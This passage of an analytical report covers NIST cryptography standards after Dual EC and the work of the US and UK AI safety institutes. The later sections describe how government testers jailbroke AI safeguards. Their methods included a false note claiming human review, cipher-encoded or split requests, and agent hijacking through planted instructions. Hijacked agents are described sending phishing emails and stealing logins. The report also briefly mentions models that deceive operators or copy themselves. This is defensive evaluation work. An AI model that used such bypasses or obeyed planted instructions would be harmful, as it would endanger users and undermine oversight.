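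Rivest's question would probably have achieved little, since an agency that had planted a back door would be unlikely to admit it. His demand for a proof is more useful because outsiders can check a proof without trusting the NSA. Richey's worry about appeals also has some historical basis. The 1989 memorandum between the agencies included an appeal procedure that froze a project while they disagreed. Felten found that a 2010 version had dropped the freeze, but the joint working group still reviewed every technique before the public saw it.

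### The duty to consult

The U.S. Code's *Computer standards program* requires NIST to consult the NSA and other agencies when it develops security standards for federal computers, but NIST can reject their advice. The stated purposes of the consultation are to improve security, avoid duplicated work and keep civilian standards compatible with those for national security systems.

Alan Grayson, a Democratic congressman from Florida, tried to end this duty in May 2014. His *Amendment Offered by Mr. Grayson of Florida* (2014) struck the words "the National Security Agency" from the list. The House science committee adopted it by voice vote, according to Access Now's *Congressional committee adopts amendment to remove NSA from crypto standard*, but the bill it belonged to never became law. A separate bill with the same purpose went to a subcommittee that July, and LegiScan's *US HB5099* (2014)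 still lists it as pending there.

Other attempts would have left the duty in place but restricted spending. In June 2014 the House adopted Grayson's proposal to stop the Defense Department from using its funds for consultations that contravened the law's aim of better security. The Congressional Record's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2015* (2014) shows that Rodney Frelinghuysen accepted the amendment but called the idea that the NSA had sabotaged security "ridiculous". A year later Thomas Massie proposed barring NIST from consulting the NSA or CIA to alter standards "except to improve information security", according to the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2016* (2015). Techdirt's *House Overwehelmingly Passes Amendments Blocking Funding For Undermining Encryption* (2015) reported that the House approved it by 383 votes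 to 43. Grayson drafted another spending restriction, *Amendment to H.R. 5293, as Reported*, in 2016.

The law still requires NIST to consult the NSA. Massie's version would probably not have stopped Dual EC, because NIST believed at the time that it was adopting a secure algorithm. Removing the duty to consult might not have stopped it either, since the algorithm reached NIST through a banking committee on which both agencies sat. Even if Congress forbade the two agencies to meet, NIST would still need enough expertise to judge a proposal that arrived by another route.

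### What NIST changed

NIST removed Dual EC from its draft standard in April 2014 and from the final version in 2015. In its reply to the advisory committee, NIST reported directing an additional $6 million to cryptographic security work. It also proposed withdrawing six old standards, including the one for the Clipper chip, which was still officially in force two decades after the chip failed.

In March 2016 NIST published its procedures in a document called NISTIR 7977, which Nextgov's *NIST pledges 'global acceptability' in crypto standards* (2016) described as part of an effort to rebuild trust. It made several commitments:

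- NIST will publicly acknowledge any contribution that significantly affects a standard. If NSA employees designed an algorithm, NIST will name the agency, though the law may prevent it from naming the individuals.
- A new algorithm's specification will explain the design and where any constants came from.
- The public will have at least 90 days to comment on a major new standard, and NIST will post the comments and its responses, as far as the law allows.
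- NIST will review each major standard at least every five years.

These rules would have exposed Dual EC's origins to many more people. But they require NIST only to describe where constants came from, which is weaker than requiring a method that outsiders can repeat. The NSA's statement that it had generated Dual EC's points "in a secure, classified way" described their origin to some extent without giving outsiders such a method. NIST also decides which contributions are significant. Its technical staff meet the NSA's every month, and both agencies normally review the records before releasing them on request.

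NIST may not have kept all its promises about the process. In its reply to the committee, it promised an appeal procedure for complaints that it had broken its own rules, but the 2016 document contains none. NIST also promised to review that document every five years, but its published history of the document lists no version after 2016.

### The post-quantum competition

A large quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which protect most internet connections. In 2016 NIST invited cryptographers to design replacements that would resist both quantum and ordinary computers. It had already run two successful competitions, for the Advanced Encryption Standard that replaced DES and for a hash function, SHA-3. The new contest followed much the same procedure:

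1. NIST published draft requirements in August 2016, took comments, and issued the final rules that December, a year before submissions closed. Outsiders could later compare its decisions with criteria it had set in advance.
2. Each team submitted a full specification, working code, test values, an estimate of the design's strength and an account of known attacks. NIST received 82 submissions and published the 69 that met its requirements.
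3. Cryptographers attacked the designs and reported their findings in papers, at conferences and on a public mailing list. The teams had a strong incentive to find faults in their rivals' work.
4. NIST cut the field to 26 candidates in January 2019 and 15 in July 2020, and published a report explaining its choices each time.
5. In July 2022 it selected four algorithms and kept four others under study.
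6. It published three draft standards in August 2023, took comments, and issued the final versions a year later.

Outside researchers found serious weaknesses in two candidates in 2022. In February, Ward Beullens, a cryptographer at IBM, showed how to break the smallest version of Rainbow, a finalist, in a weekend on a laptop. That summer, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven broke SIKE, one of four designs that NIST had just kept for further study, in about an hour on a single processor core. SIKE had survived almost five years of public scrutiny, so although surviving a competition is good evidence that a design is strong, it doesn't guarantee it.

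The main encryption standard to come out of the contest, ML-KEM, also lacks the feature that made Dual EC dangerous. It relies on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In simplified form, a user publishes A and b, where:

b = As + e (mod q)

Here A is a table of numbers, s is the secret, and e is a list of small random errors. Without the errors, anyone could find s with ordinary algebra, but no one knows a practical way to find it when they are included, at the sizes the standard uses. Each user's software generates its own A from a fresh random seed, using a public hash function, and publishes the seed so anyone can check that A came from it. With Dual EC, the NSA had chosen one set of points for everyone.

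A competition protects users less if the host changes the winner afterwards. In 2013 NIST proposed making SHA-3 faster by lowering its resistance to certain attacks. The winning designers thought the change reasonable, but after the NSA leaks many cryptographers objected, and NIST dropped it that November. The proposal was probably made in good faith, but by then people would no longer accept a weaker setting on the strength of NIST's technical argument alone.

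### Simon and Speck

The NSA used a more traditional process for Simon and Speck, two ciphers for small devices. It designed them itself, published them in June 2013, and asked the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to adopt them. Outside researchers had broken only versions with fewer rounds than the full ciphers. But the designers at first published little about their own security analysis, so other countries' experts could not see what the NSA had tested or why it had chosen its safety margins.

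Reuters reported in September 2017 that experts from countries including Germany, Japan and Israel had resisted the ciphers. They feared that the NSA was promoting the ciphers because it knew how to break them. The NSA agreed to drop all but the strongest versions, but the ISO committee abandoned the proposal in 2018. A different ISO committee adopted both ciphers for radio tags later that year.

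Nobody had shown that Simon or Speck contained a back door. The allies rejected them as a direct result of Dual EC, and both may have been good ciphers. NIST fared better with its own competition for cryptography suited to small devices. In 2023 it chose Ascon, by a European team, from 57 submissions. Foreign experts seem to have been more willing to accept NIST as the host of a contest than the NSA as a designer.

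### Bernstein's records lawsuit

The NSA did not enter a design in the post-quantum contest, but its mathematicians tried to break the candidates and advised NIST. The agency could still have influenced the result in a subtler way, because NIST had to choose among several surviving candidates. If the NSA knew of a secret weakness in one, it could have recommended that one and cited a respectable reason such as speed.

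In March 2022, Daniel J. Bernstein, a cryptographer at the University of Illinois Chicago, asked NIST for the records of its post-quantum cryptography project, including those of its meetings with the NSA. NIST had produced nothing by August, when he sued. *NSA, NIST, and post-quantum cryptography* (Bernstein, 2022), the blog post announcing the lawsuit, quotes a line from an internal NSA history of the DES period: "narrowing the encryption problem to a single, influential algorithm might drive out competitors". The first records arrived in September.

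According to Bernstein's second records request, *Newer records regarding NSA, NIST, and post-quantum cryptography*, the records from his first request contained no communications between NIST and the NSA. The second request led to a second lawsuit in October 2023, and the government was still delivering records in November 2025. In *NSA-NIST-PQC FOIA highlights*, Bernstein argues that NIST's post-quantum team was mostly NSA staff and that NIST hid project documents it had promised to publish. He also quotes a NIST record in which the agency boasts that it had "rebuilt international trust in NIST encryption processes".

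He has a strong case that NIST was secretive. In slides from 2020, NIST acknowledged that feedback from the NSA had led to changes in one of its reports, but outsiders could not read the feedback. NIST had promised to acknowledge such contributions, and it had told the public that it had "shown all our work". He should not have had to sue twice to find out what the NSA contributed.

There is much less evidence that the NSA weakened the result. A list of team members does not show who made the decisions, and NIST denies concealing the NSA's role. The NSA has told operators of national security systems to use the strongest version of ML-KEM, although the Defense Department had also used Dual EC. Bernstein has an interest in the outcome because he helped design several of the competing algorithms, one of which NIST selected.

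His technical complaint is easier to test. In October 2023 Bernstein argued that NIST had miscalculated the strength of Kyber-512, the smallest version of the algorithm that became ML-KEM. He said NIST had multiplied two costs that it should have added. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack repeats a step 2^100 times, and each step needs 2^20 operations for arithmetic and the equivalent of 2^30 for fetching data from memory. The total is:

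2^100 × (2^20 + 2^30) ≈ 2^130

Multiplying the two figures instead gives 2^150, which makes the attack look about a million times harder. Dustin Moody, who led the project at NIST, told New Scientist that NIST disagreed with Bernstein's analysis and that the question was not scientifically certain. He said Kyber-512 met the required level, but that NIST recommended the next size up.

The algorithm and the attacks are public, so other cryptographers can redo this calculation. They can also use a larger version of the algorithm without waiting for NIST to admit a mistake.

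In 2025 the dispute moved to the committee that writes the internet's security protocols. Slashdot's *Cryptologist DJB Alleges NSA is Pushing an End to Backup Algorithms* reports Daniel J. Bernstein's objection to using post-quantum encryption without an older algorithm alongside it. When the two are combined, an attacker has to break both. SIKE's failure is a good argument for this precaution, whatever the NSA's motives for opposing it.

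### The lattice results of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography. An internal version of its model Claude had found the results, and a computer had checked the proofs, as The Record reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). Three of the papers supported the security of some lattice systems. The fourth described a new attack, a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time.

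"Structured" means that the table A follows a pattern. In ML-KEM, 256 numbers determine a block of 256 × 256, which keeps keys small and calculations fast but might also help an attacker. "Quasi-polynomial" describes how quickly the work grows with the size n of the problem. An example is n^(log₂ n), which for n = 1,024 is 2^100, whereas an exponential attack taking 2^n steps would need 2^1,024. Such a result is alarming in theory, but whether anyone can use it to break a particular standard depends on whether the attack applies to the standard's exact problem and how many steps it takes at the standard's sizes.

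The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, addressed that question in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). It found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or the related signature standard, ML-DSA. It expected the attack to improve, but still advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography. On 3 December, NIST's *Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* said that the agency had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

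Readers could compare NIST's conclusion with the panel's, and a cryptographer who doubted both could examine the published attack and standards. NIST's confidence may still prove misplaced if the attack improves, but people outside NIST can notice if it does.

A second post-quantum algorithm based on different mathematics would help against this attack, but a hybrid with an older algorithm would not, because a quantum computer able to run the attack could probably break the older algorithm too. Rivest recommended in 2014 that NIST offer alternatives based on different assumptions, and NIST has partly done so. One of its signature standards relies only on hash functions, and in 2025 it chose HQC, which uses error-correcting codes, as a backup for ML-KEM.

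That same week, US officials urged a faster switch to post-quantum cryptography because of unpublished discoveries about the encryption now in use, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that these discoveries were unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Banks and software companies had to decide how urgently to act without being able to examine the evidence, though there may be good reasons to withhold a working attack until people have had time to protect themselves.

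## 2023–2025: AI safety institutes take on national security work

NIST was still finishing its post-quantum standards when it took on AI testing. In November 2023 the Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) within NIST, and Britain set up its own AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) in its science ministry. Both soon had help from defence and intelligence agencies. In 2025 both governments dropped "safety" from their institutes' names and shifted their work further towards national security.

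### The founding mandates

The British institute began earlier in 2023 as a taskforce. The UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), its first progress report, argued that "a neutral third party" had to develop the tests because AI companies would otherwise be assessing their own systems. This neutrality meant independence from the companies but did not extend to the security services. Three of the taskforce's first seven advisers worked in national security, including Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA. The same board went on to advise the institute, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

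When Ian Hogarth arrived as the taskforce's chair in June 2023, the ministry employed one researcher with experience of frontier models. Hogarth recruited from companies, universities and nonprofits, and by May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, according to UK AISI's *Fourth progress report*.

The founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), listed four subjects for testing:

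- Misuse, such as help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons.
- Harm to society, including biased answers, manipulation and damage to privacy or democracy.
- Weaknesses in a system's safeguards and security.
- Loss of human control, for example over a model that deceives its operators or copies itself.

The paper argued that only governments could test for national security risks, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. It also said that UK AISI would not regulate companies, declare any system safe or decide whether a company could release it.

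US AISI was founded with the less specific task of developing tests and guidelines for safe AI. The White House also expected it to write guidance for regulators on matters such as watermarking and algorithmic discrimination. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that provided for access to their major new models before and after release. It planned to work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to both companies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

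In November 2024 US AISI set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. Its first members came from the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. They would help design tests and carry out joint assessments. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks among the taskforce's subjects, along with "conventional military capabilities", which neither institute had named as a subject before.

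The NSA had a weaker position on the taskforce than in the working group it and NIST created in 1989. The civilian institute chaired the taskforce, and the announcement gave no member the power to stop a project.

### The 2024 joint tests

The two institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024 and OpenAI's o1 before its release that December. They examined both models' abilities in hacking, biology, and software and AI development. They also tested Claude's safeguards.

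The American testers measured hacking ability with Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges that Stanford researchers had collected from competitions. Each challenge requires the model to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. The testers' software gives the model the task, runs each command the model proposes and returns the result. In the o1 test, an attempt failed if the model had not found the text after 100 messages. Each model had ten attempts at each challenge, and a challenge counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

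The table gives some of the results that NIST published, with the best score among the older models that the institutes tested for comparison.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best older model | o1 | Best older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Improving a machine-learning model (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
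| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Some of these gaps are too small to mean much. On the hacking challenges, Claude solved 13 of 40 and the best older model solved 14. The standard error, a measure of how much a score might have varied with a different set of tasks, is roughly:

√(0.325 × 0.675 / 40) ≈ 0.074

That is 7.4 percentage points, about three times the gap between the two models.

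In biology, the American testers used public multiple-choice questions about laboratory research. Claude mostly scored well below human experts, but with software tools it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences.

NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that most of the publicly known jailbreaks the US institute tried got past the model's safeguards, and that the UK institute could also get past them routinely. The institutes published these results even though Anthropic was giving them access voluntarily.

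Both institutes had limited time to test before release and shared their findings with the company first. The version of o1 they received lacked some of the protections the public version had, and the testers had to work around its trouble using software tools. In their technical report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned that they had spent much less on each task than a human expert would cost, so the scores might understate what a determined user could achieve. They also told readers not to treat the results as a sign that the model was safe to release.

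Specialists from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency served as advisers. According to the technical report on o1 by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), they read records of the hacking attempts by o1 and the older models and commented on how realistic the challenges were and how useful the models might be for real attacks. The scores came from an automatic check that anyone with the public challenges could repeat.

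The institutes published a technical report on Claude that is more than 40 pages long and includes the instructions the American testers gave to the AI that graded answers. But UK AISI withheld its biology findings on both models, and 32 of its 47 hacking challenges were private.

The detail lets readers catch mistakes. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, a summary for the public, scores o1 at 36% on the British challenges at "cybersecurity apprentice" level, ten points behind the best older model. The technical report scores it at 46%, the same as that model. At least one figure must be wrong. Outsiders could not have noticed a similar error in the British biology findings.

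### The nuclear classifier

The joint tests relied mostly on knowledge that was not secret, unlike tests involving nuclear weapons. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for American nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Its staff looked for ways people could misuse the model, for instance to develop a weapon, and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

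Anthropic lacked the secret knowledge needed to judge the most sensitive answers. The NNSA could not simply hand it over, and Anthropic did not want to give the NNSA its users' conversations. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how they worked around both problems:

1. After a year of testing, the NNSA wrote a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic.
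2. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as harmful or benign, much as a spam filter sorts email.
3. Anthropic generated artificial test prompts from examples that the NNSA supplied, and ran them through the classifier. There were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.
4. The NNSA checked the labels, and Anthropic revised the classifier and repeated the test.

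The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged no benign ones, and was right 96.2% of the time overall. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) pointed out that it missed the other 5.2% of harmful prompts.

The perfect score on benign prompts is weaker evidence than it looks. Every error was a missed harmful prompt, so if h is the share of prompts that were harmful:

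0.052 × h = 0.038, so h ≈ 0.73

If there were about 300 prompts, only about 80 were benign. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of benign conversations would still have a 45% chance of getting all 80 right (0.99^80 ≈ 0.45). That error rate would matter in practice because hardly any real conversations are about building a bomb. Among 100,000 harmless nuclear conversations and ten harmful ones, the classifier would raise 1,000 false alarms and correctly flag nine or ten harmful conversations.

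Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on part of Claude's real traffic. News from the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of those conversations. A second system, which reviews flagged conversations as a group, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's testers, who did not know it was running. These are encouraging signs, but Anthropic gave no error rates for real traffic.

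Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, called Anthropic's promise "security theater". The institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan* recounts her argument that the classifier is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. Her argument is not quite right, because a model could also help by collecting and explaining public material. But the classifier's value does depend on how dangerous Claude's answers were, and Anthropic's account does not include what the NNSA found.

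### Two new names

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed UK AISI the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team that would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse, and a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

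In January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden order behind US AISI. On 3 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the institute into CAISI. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) told it to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. CAISI would also work with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, but the statement did not name anyone to lead classified evaluations. CAISI later renegotiated the 2024 agreements with the companies to fit its new instructions, according to NIST.

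| Subject | Britain, 2023 | Britain, February 2025 | US, 2023–24 | US, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, biological and chemical risks | Included | Main focus | Included | Main focus |
| Crime | Mainly online crime | New team; fraud and child abuse images added | Not listed | Not listed |
| Bias and wider social harm | Included | Bias dropped | Guidance on discrimination | Not listed |
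| Loss of human control | Included | Kept | Not singled out | Not listed |
| Foreign models | Not singled out | Test models from anywhere | Not singled out | Check adversaries' models for back doors and foreign influence |
| Resisting foreign regulation | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Included |

Kyle said that the institute's work would not change, and told Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focused on" (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 24th February 2025*, 2025). The founding paper contradicts this, since harm to society was one of its four subjects. The Independent also reported that the institute's remit still covered wider social effects when Kyle made the change. Kyle's claim was more accurate about the testing, since the published tests changed less than the mandate did. The joint tests of Claude and o1 did not cover bias, and neither did the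 first model results that UK AISI published, in May 2024.

Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change "disappointing", according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025). In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) responded to this kind of concern by pointing to his ministry's other programmes, including a competition for ways to reduce bias. The competition may produce useful tools, but it does not replace testing a model before release. Kyle did address loss of control, warning that risks might come "from the models themselves".

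Lutnick presented the American change as an end to censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". That was an odd description, since the institute tested models under voluntary agreements and could not block a release. Paulo Carvao saw a real shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition (Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities, not semantics*). Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, thought the institute's core mission had survived (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Both were partly right, because CAISI kept the testing but also had to assess foreign rivals' models while working to ensure American "dominance" of international AI standards. That combination gives other countries a reason to doubt its findings.

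### The argument over "safety"

Supporters of the security work argue that it brings expertise, political survival and money. The evidence is strongest for expertise. The NNSA knew things about nuclear weapons that Anthropic could not have learned elsewhere. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* also credits government testers with finding a range of weaknesses that the company used to improve its defences. But Anthropic has reason to praise officials it works with, and it described the weaknesses only in general terms.

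National security work plausibly helped US AISI survive politically. The institute outlasted the order that created it, and the new administration kept the tests it could describe as national security. But companies also wanted a point of contact in the government, so security may not have been why the institute survived. There is little sign that the work brought extra money. TRAINS members promised to contribute staff and equipment, but CAISI's budget was still only $10 million in 2026.

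UK AISI also remained open about some of its work while doing security work. In its review of 2025, it described exercises and briefings with national security partners, as well as free testing software that governments, companies and academics were using.

The critics object mainly to the tests themselves. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accuse AI companies and AI safety groups of "safety revisionism", meaning that they keep the vocabulary of safety engineering but abandon its methods. In traditional safety engineering, society first decides how much risk it will accept, and engineers then have to show that a particular system stays within that limit in a particular use. Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 10^-4 deaths per person per year, or 100 deaths a year for every million people.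 Governments have not agreed on a comparable limit for AI, so companies choose their own.

Capability tests measure what a general-purpose model can do, so they don't establish whether a particular system is reliable enough for a military task. Khlaaf and West contrast this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements. A model that solves hacking puzzles may still be too unreliable to translate intercepted messages or recommend targets. Khlaaf and West criticise a Pentagon taskforce for relying on capability tests instead of established military methods, and say that UK AISI took a similar approach. They also warn that company secrecy and military classification together could hide a system's failures from independent scrutiny.

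Safety engineers hold protective systems to a demanding standard. They rate a system on four levels by how often it fails when needed. The lowest level allows failures between 1% and 10% of the time, and the highest between 0.001% and 0.01%. Missing 5.2% of harmful prompts would put the nuclear classifier in the lowest level. The comparison is rough because the classifier is only one of several protections and because people who want to evade it can keep rewording their questions until one gets through.

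Khlaaf and West argue persuasively that a capability test should not decide whether the military can rely on a model. Their case against the institutes is weaker. The institutes used the 2024 tests to find out what a malicious user might get out of a model, which is a different and useful question, and they said plainly that the results did not show the models were safe. Khlaaf and West mention UK AISI only briefly and do not identify a test in which the institute lowered an existing standard.

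In 2023, while at the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf was due to lead its work on AI and cybersecurity with the taskforce. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, she took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to military uses of AI. She welcomed the possibility that the institute would investigate their risks, but feared that superficial tests would give the systems "a clean chit". Kyle's letter describes a narrower task for the laboratory, helping to assess scientific abilities that have both peaceful and harmful uses. Still, a minister who wanted to buy a military system could cite a good result from the institute even if its report contained warnings.

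Khlaaf also wanted evaluators kept apart from industry partnerships. On the day the institute was renamed, Kyle announced a separate agreement with Anthropic to explore using its models in public services. Another government unit negotiated the agreement, and three months earlier the institute had reported publicly that users could routinely bypass Claude's safeguards. But Kyle was the minister responsible for testing Anthropic's models, and he now also had a public stake in their success.

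## September 2025–May 2026: what CAISI could test and what it published

CAISI kept the early access to American models that its predecessor negotiated in 2024, but it changed what it published. From September 2025 to May 2026, it issued three evaluations, all of Chinese models. During this period, the public learned about flaws in American products mainly from the companies that made them.

### The agreements

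On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. According to NIST, the agreements cover testing models before and after release, as well as other research with the companies. The agreements support classified testing, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. Developers often supply model versions with fewer safeguards.

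NIST announced the agreements but did not publish their texts, so outsiders don't know how long before release CAISI receives a model, whether a company can object to publication, or which agencies may keep the results. NIST said only that the agreements allow testing in classified environments, although Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the models "will be tested in classified environments". CAISI may have done most of its testing on unclassified computers.

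### What a model without safeguards reveals

CAISI distinguishes model-level safeguards, which come from training, from system-level safeguards, which are the filters around the model. Both lower the score on a test of dangerous abilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model can complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks but refuses or gets blocked nine times out of ten:

0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06

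The tester records 6%, while a criminal who finds a way past the safeguards gets 60%.

Unprotected versions also help testers study the safeguards. Anthropic gave government testers a range of versions, from unprotected to fully protected, so that they could develop an attack on the unprotected model and then refine it against progressively stronger defences. It also showed them its classifiers' scores for each attempt, so they could see whether a change of wording had brought them closer to success, whereas an ordinary attacker learns only that an attempt failed.

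A model tested with "safeguards disabled" may still have some safeguards. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested the American models' capabilities with their system-level safeguards switched off, but the models kept their trained tendency to refuse. Their scores may therefore understate what they can do.

CAISI also used those American models through cloud services, so it did not have their weights. Someone with the weights can retrain a model to stop refusing requests, or examine its internal workings. CAISI downloaded the Chinese models' weights from a public website and ran them on its own servers, so in this respect it had fuller access to the Chinese models than to the American models it compared them with.

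The public terms give CAISI no right to a developer's training data, which would help a tester check whether a model was trained on the test questions. They also give it no right to the developer's internal test results, although companies have volunteered some. CAISI cannot delay a release, whereas the FDA can keep a medicine off the market until the manufacturer answers its questions. If CAISI finds a problem, it can only report it and rely on the company to fix it.

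### Flaws that developers fixed

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. Early access helped CAISI's testers understand how the system fitted together, and they attacked it after its release in July 2025.

CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in an OpenAI agent, but at first thought OpenAI's other protections made both useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it would have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

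UK AISI worked on a different problem, OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. From May 2025, OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of new safeguards, models with some protections removed, internal policy documents, and the written reasoning of the AI monitors that watch for misuse. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, methods that get past the safeguards for almost any harmful question. They would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and they would attack it again.

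UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some described configuration faults that let harmful material into or out of the product without triggering any check. By the end, getting past the whole system took sophisticated techniques, and the testers set off many alarms while developing them. OpenAI had turned off account bans so that the testers could continue, but a real attacker would probably have been banned before succeeding.

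Testers from both institutes got past an early Anthropic classifier by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the exchange. They also hid harmful requests in ciphers or split them into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses individually, but one universal jailbreak led it to restructure its safeguards.

The companies wrote these accounts and chose what to include. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards, but outsiders cannot judge how serious each flaw was or whether others remain. The main facts are still credible, because OpenAI had little reason to invent a flaw that let strangers take over its customers' sessions.

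Both companies praised the testers' national security expertise, but the attacks they describe don't seem to have required classified information. The testers needed deep access, several months, and knowledge of both computer security and machine learning.

### The first DeepSeek report

CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to study frontier models from China and publish the results. CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some of them public and some private, and found that:

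- The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in hacking and software engineering, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.
- An American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model to reach a similar level of performance on 13 benchmarks. It was GPT-5-mini, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).
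- Agents built on R1-0528, the DeepSeek model that best resisted attack, were 12 times as likely as those using American frontier models to obey an attacker's planted instructions. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.
- When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.
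- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI described the results as preliminary, acknowledged limitations in its measurement methods, and said it was not asserting any model's general superiority, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*. Lutnick's conclusion appeared near the top of the government's announcement, so many readers will have seen it without these caveats.

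In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford called the evaluation a political "hit piece". He makes AI models without the usual refusals, which gives him a stake in the argument, but some of his objections are good.

He complained that CAISI had not tested other open models, such as Llama and Mistral, which also tend to have weaker protections than models a company runs on its own servers. This is only partly right, because CAISI did test gpt-oss, which anyone can download. But one other open model is too few to show whether the weaknesses were specific to DeepSeek or common to open models.

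He also objected that CAISI had not tested American models for American bias. A test for Chinese government narratives can show that DeepSeek repeats them more often than GPT-5 does, but not which model is more biased overall.

Hartford was right that nobody outside CAISI could reproduce its results on the private benchmarks, though anyone with enough computing power can run the public ones. He also pointed out that CAISI offered no evidence of spyware or back doors in the models, although its mandate included looking for back doors.

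His argument about privacy is weaker. He accused CAISI of confusing DeepSeek's own app, which sends data to China, with a downloaded copy, which sends nothing. That distinction matters for spying by the developer but not for hijacking, because an agent that obeys instructions hidden in an email can give away its user's passwords wherever the model runs.

CAISI does not appear to have answered Hartford directly. Its later reports addressed some of his objections, which may or may not have been intentional.

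### Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro

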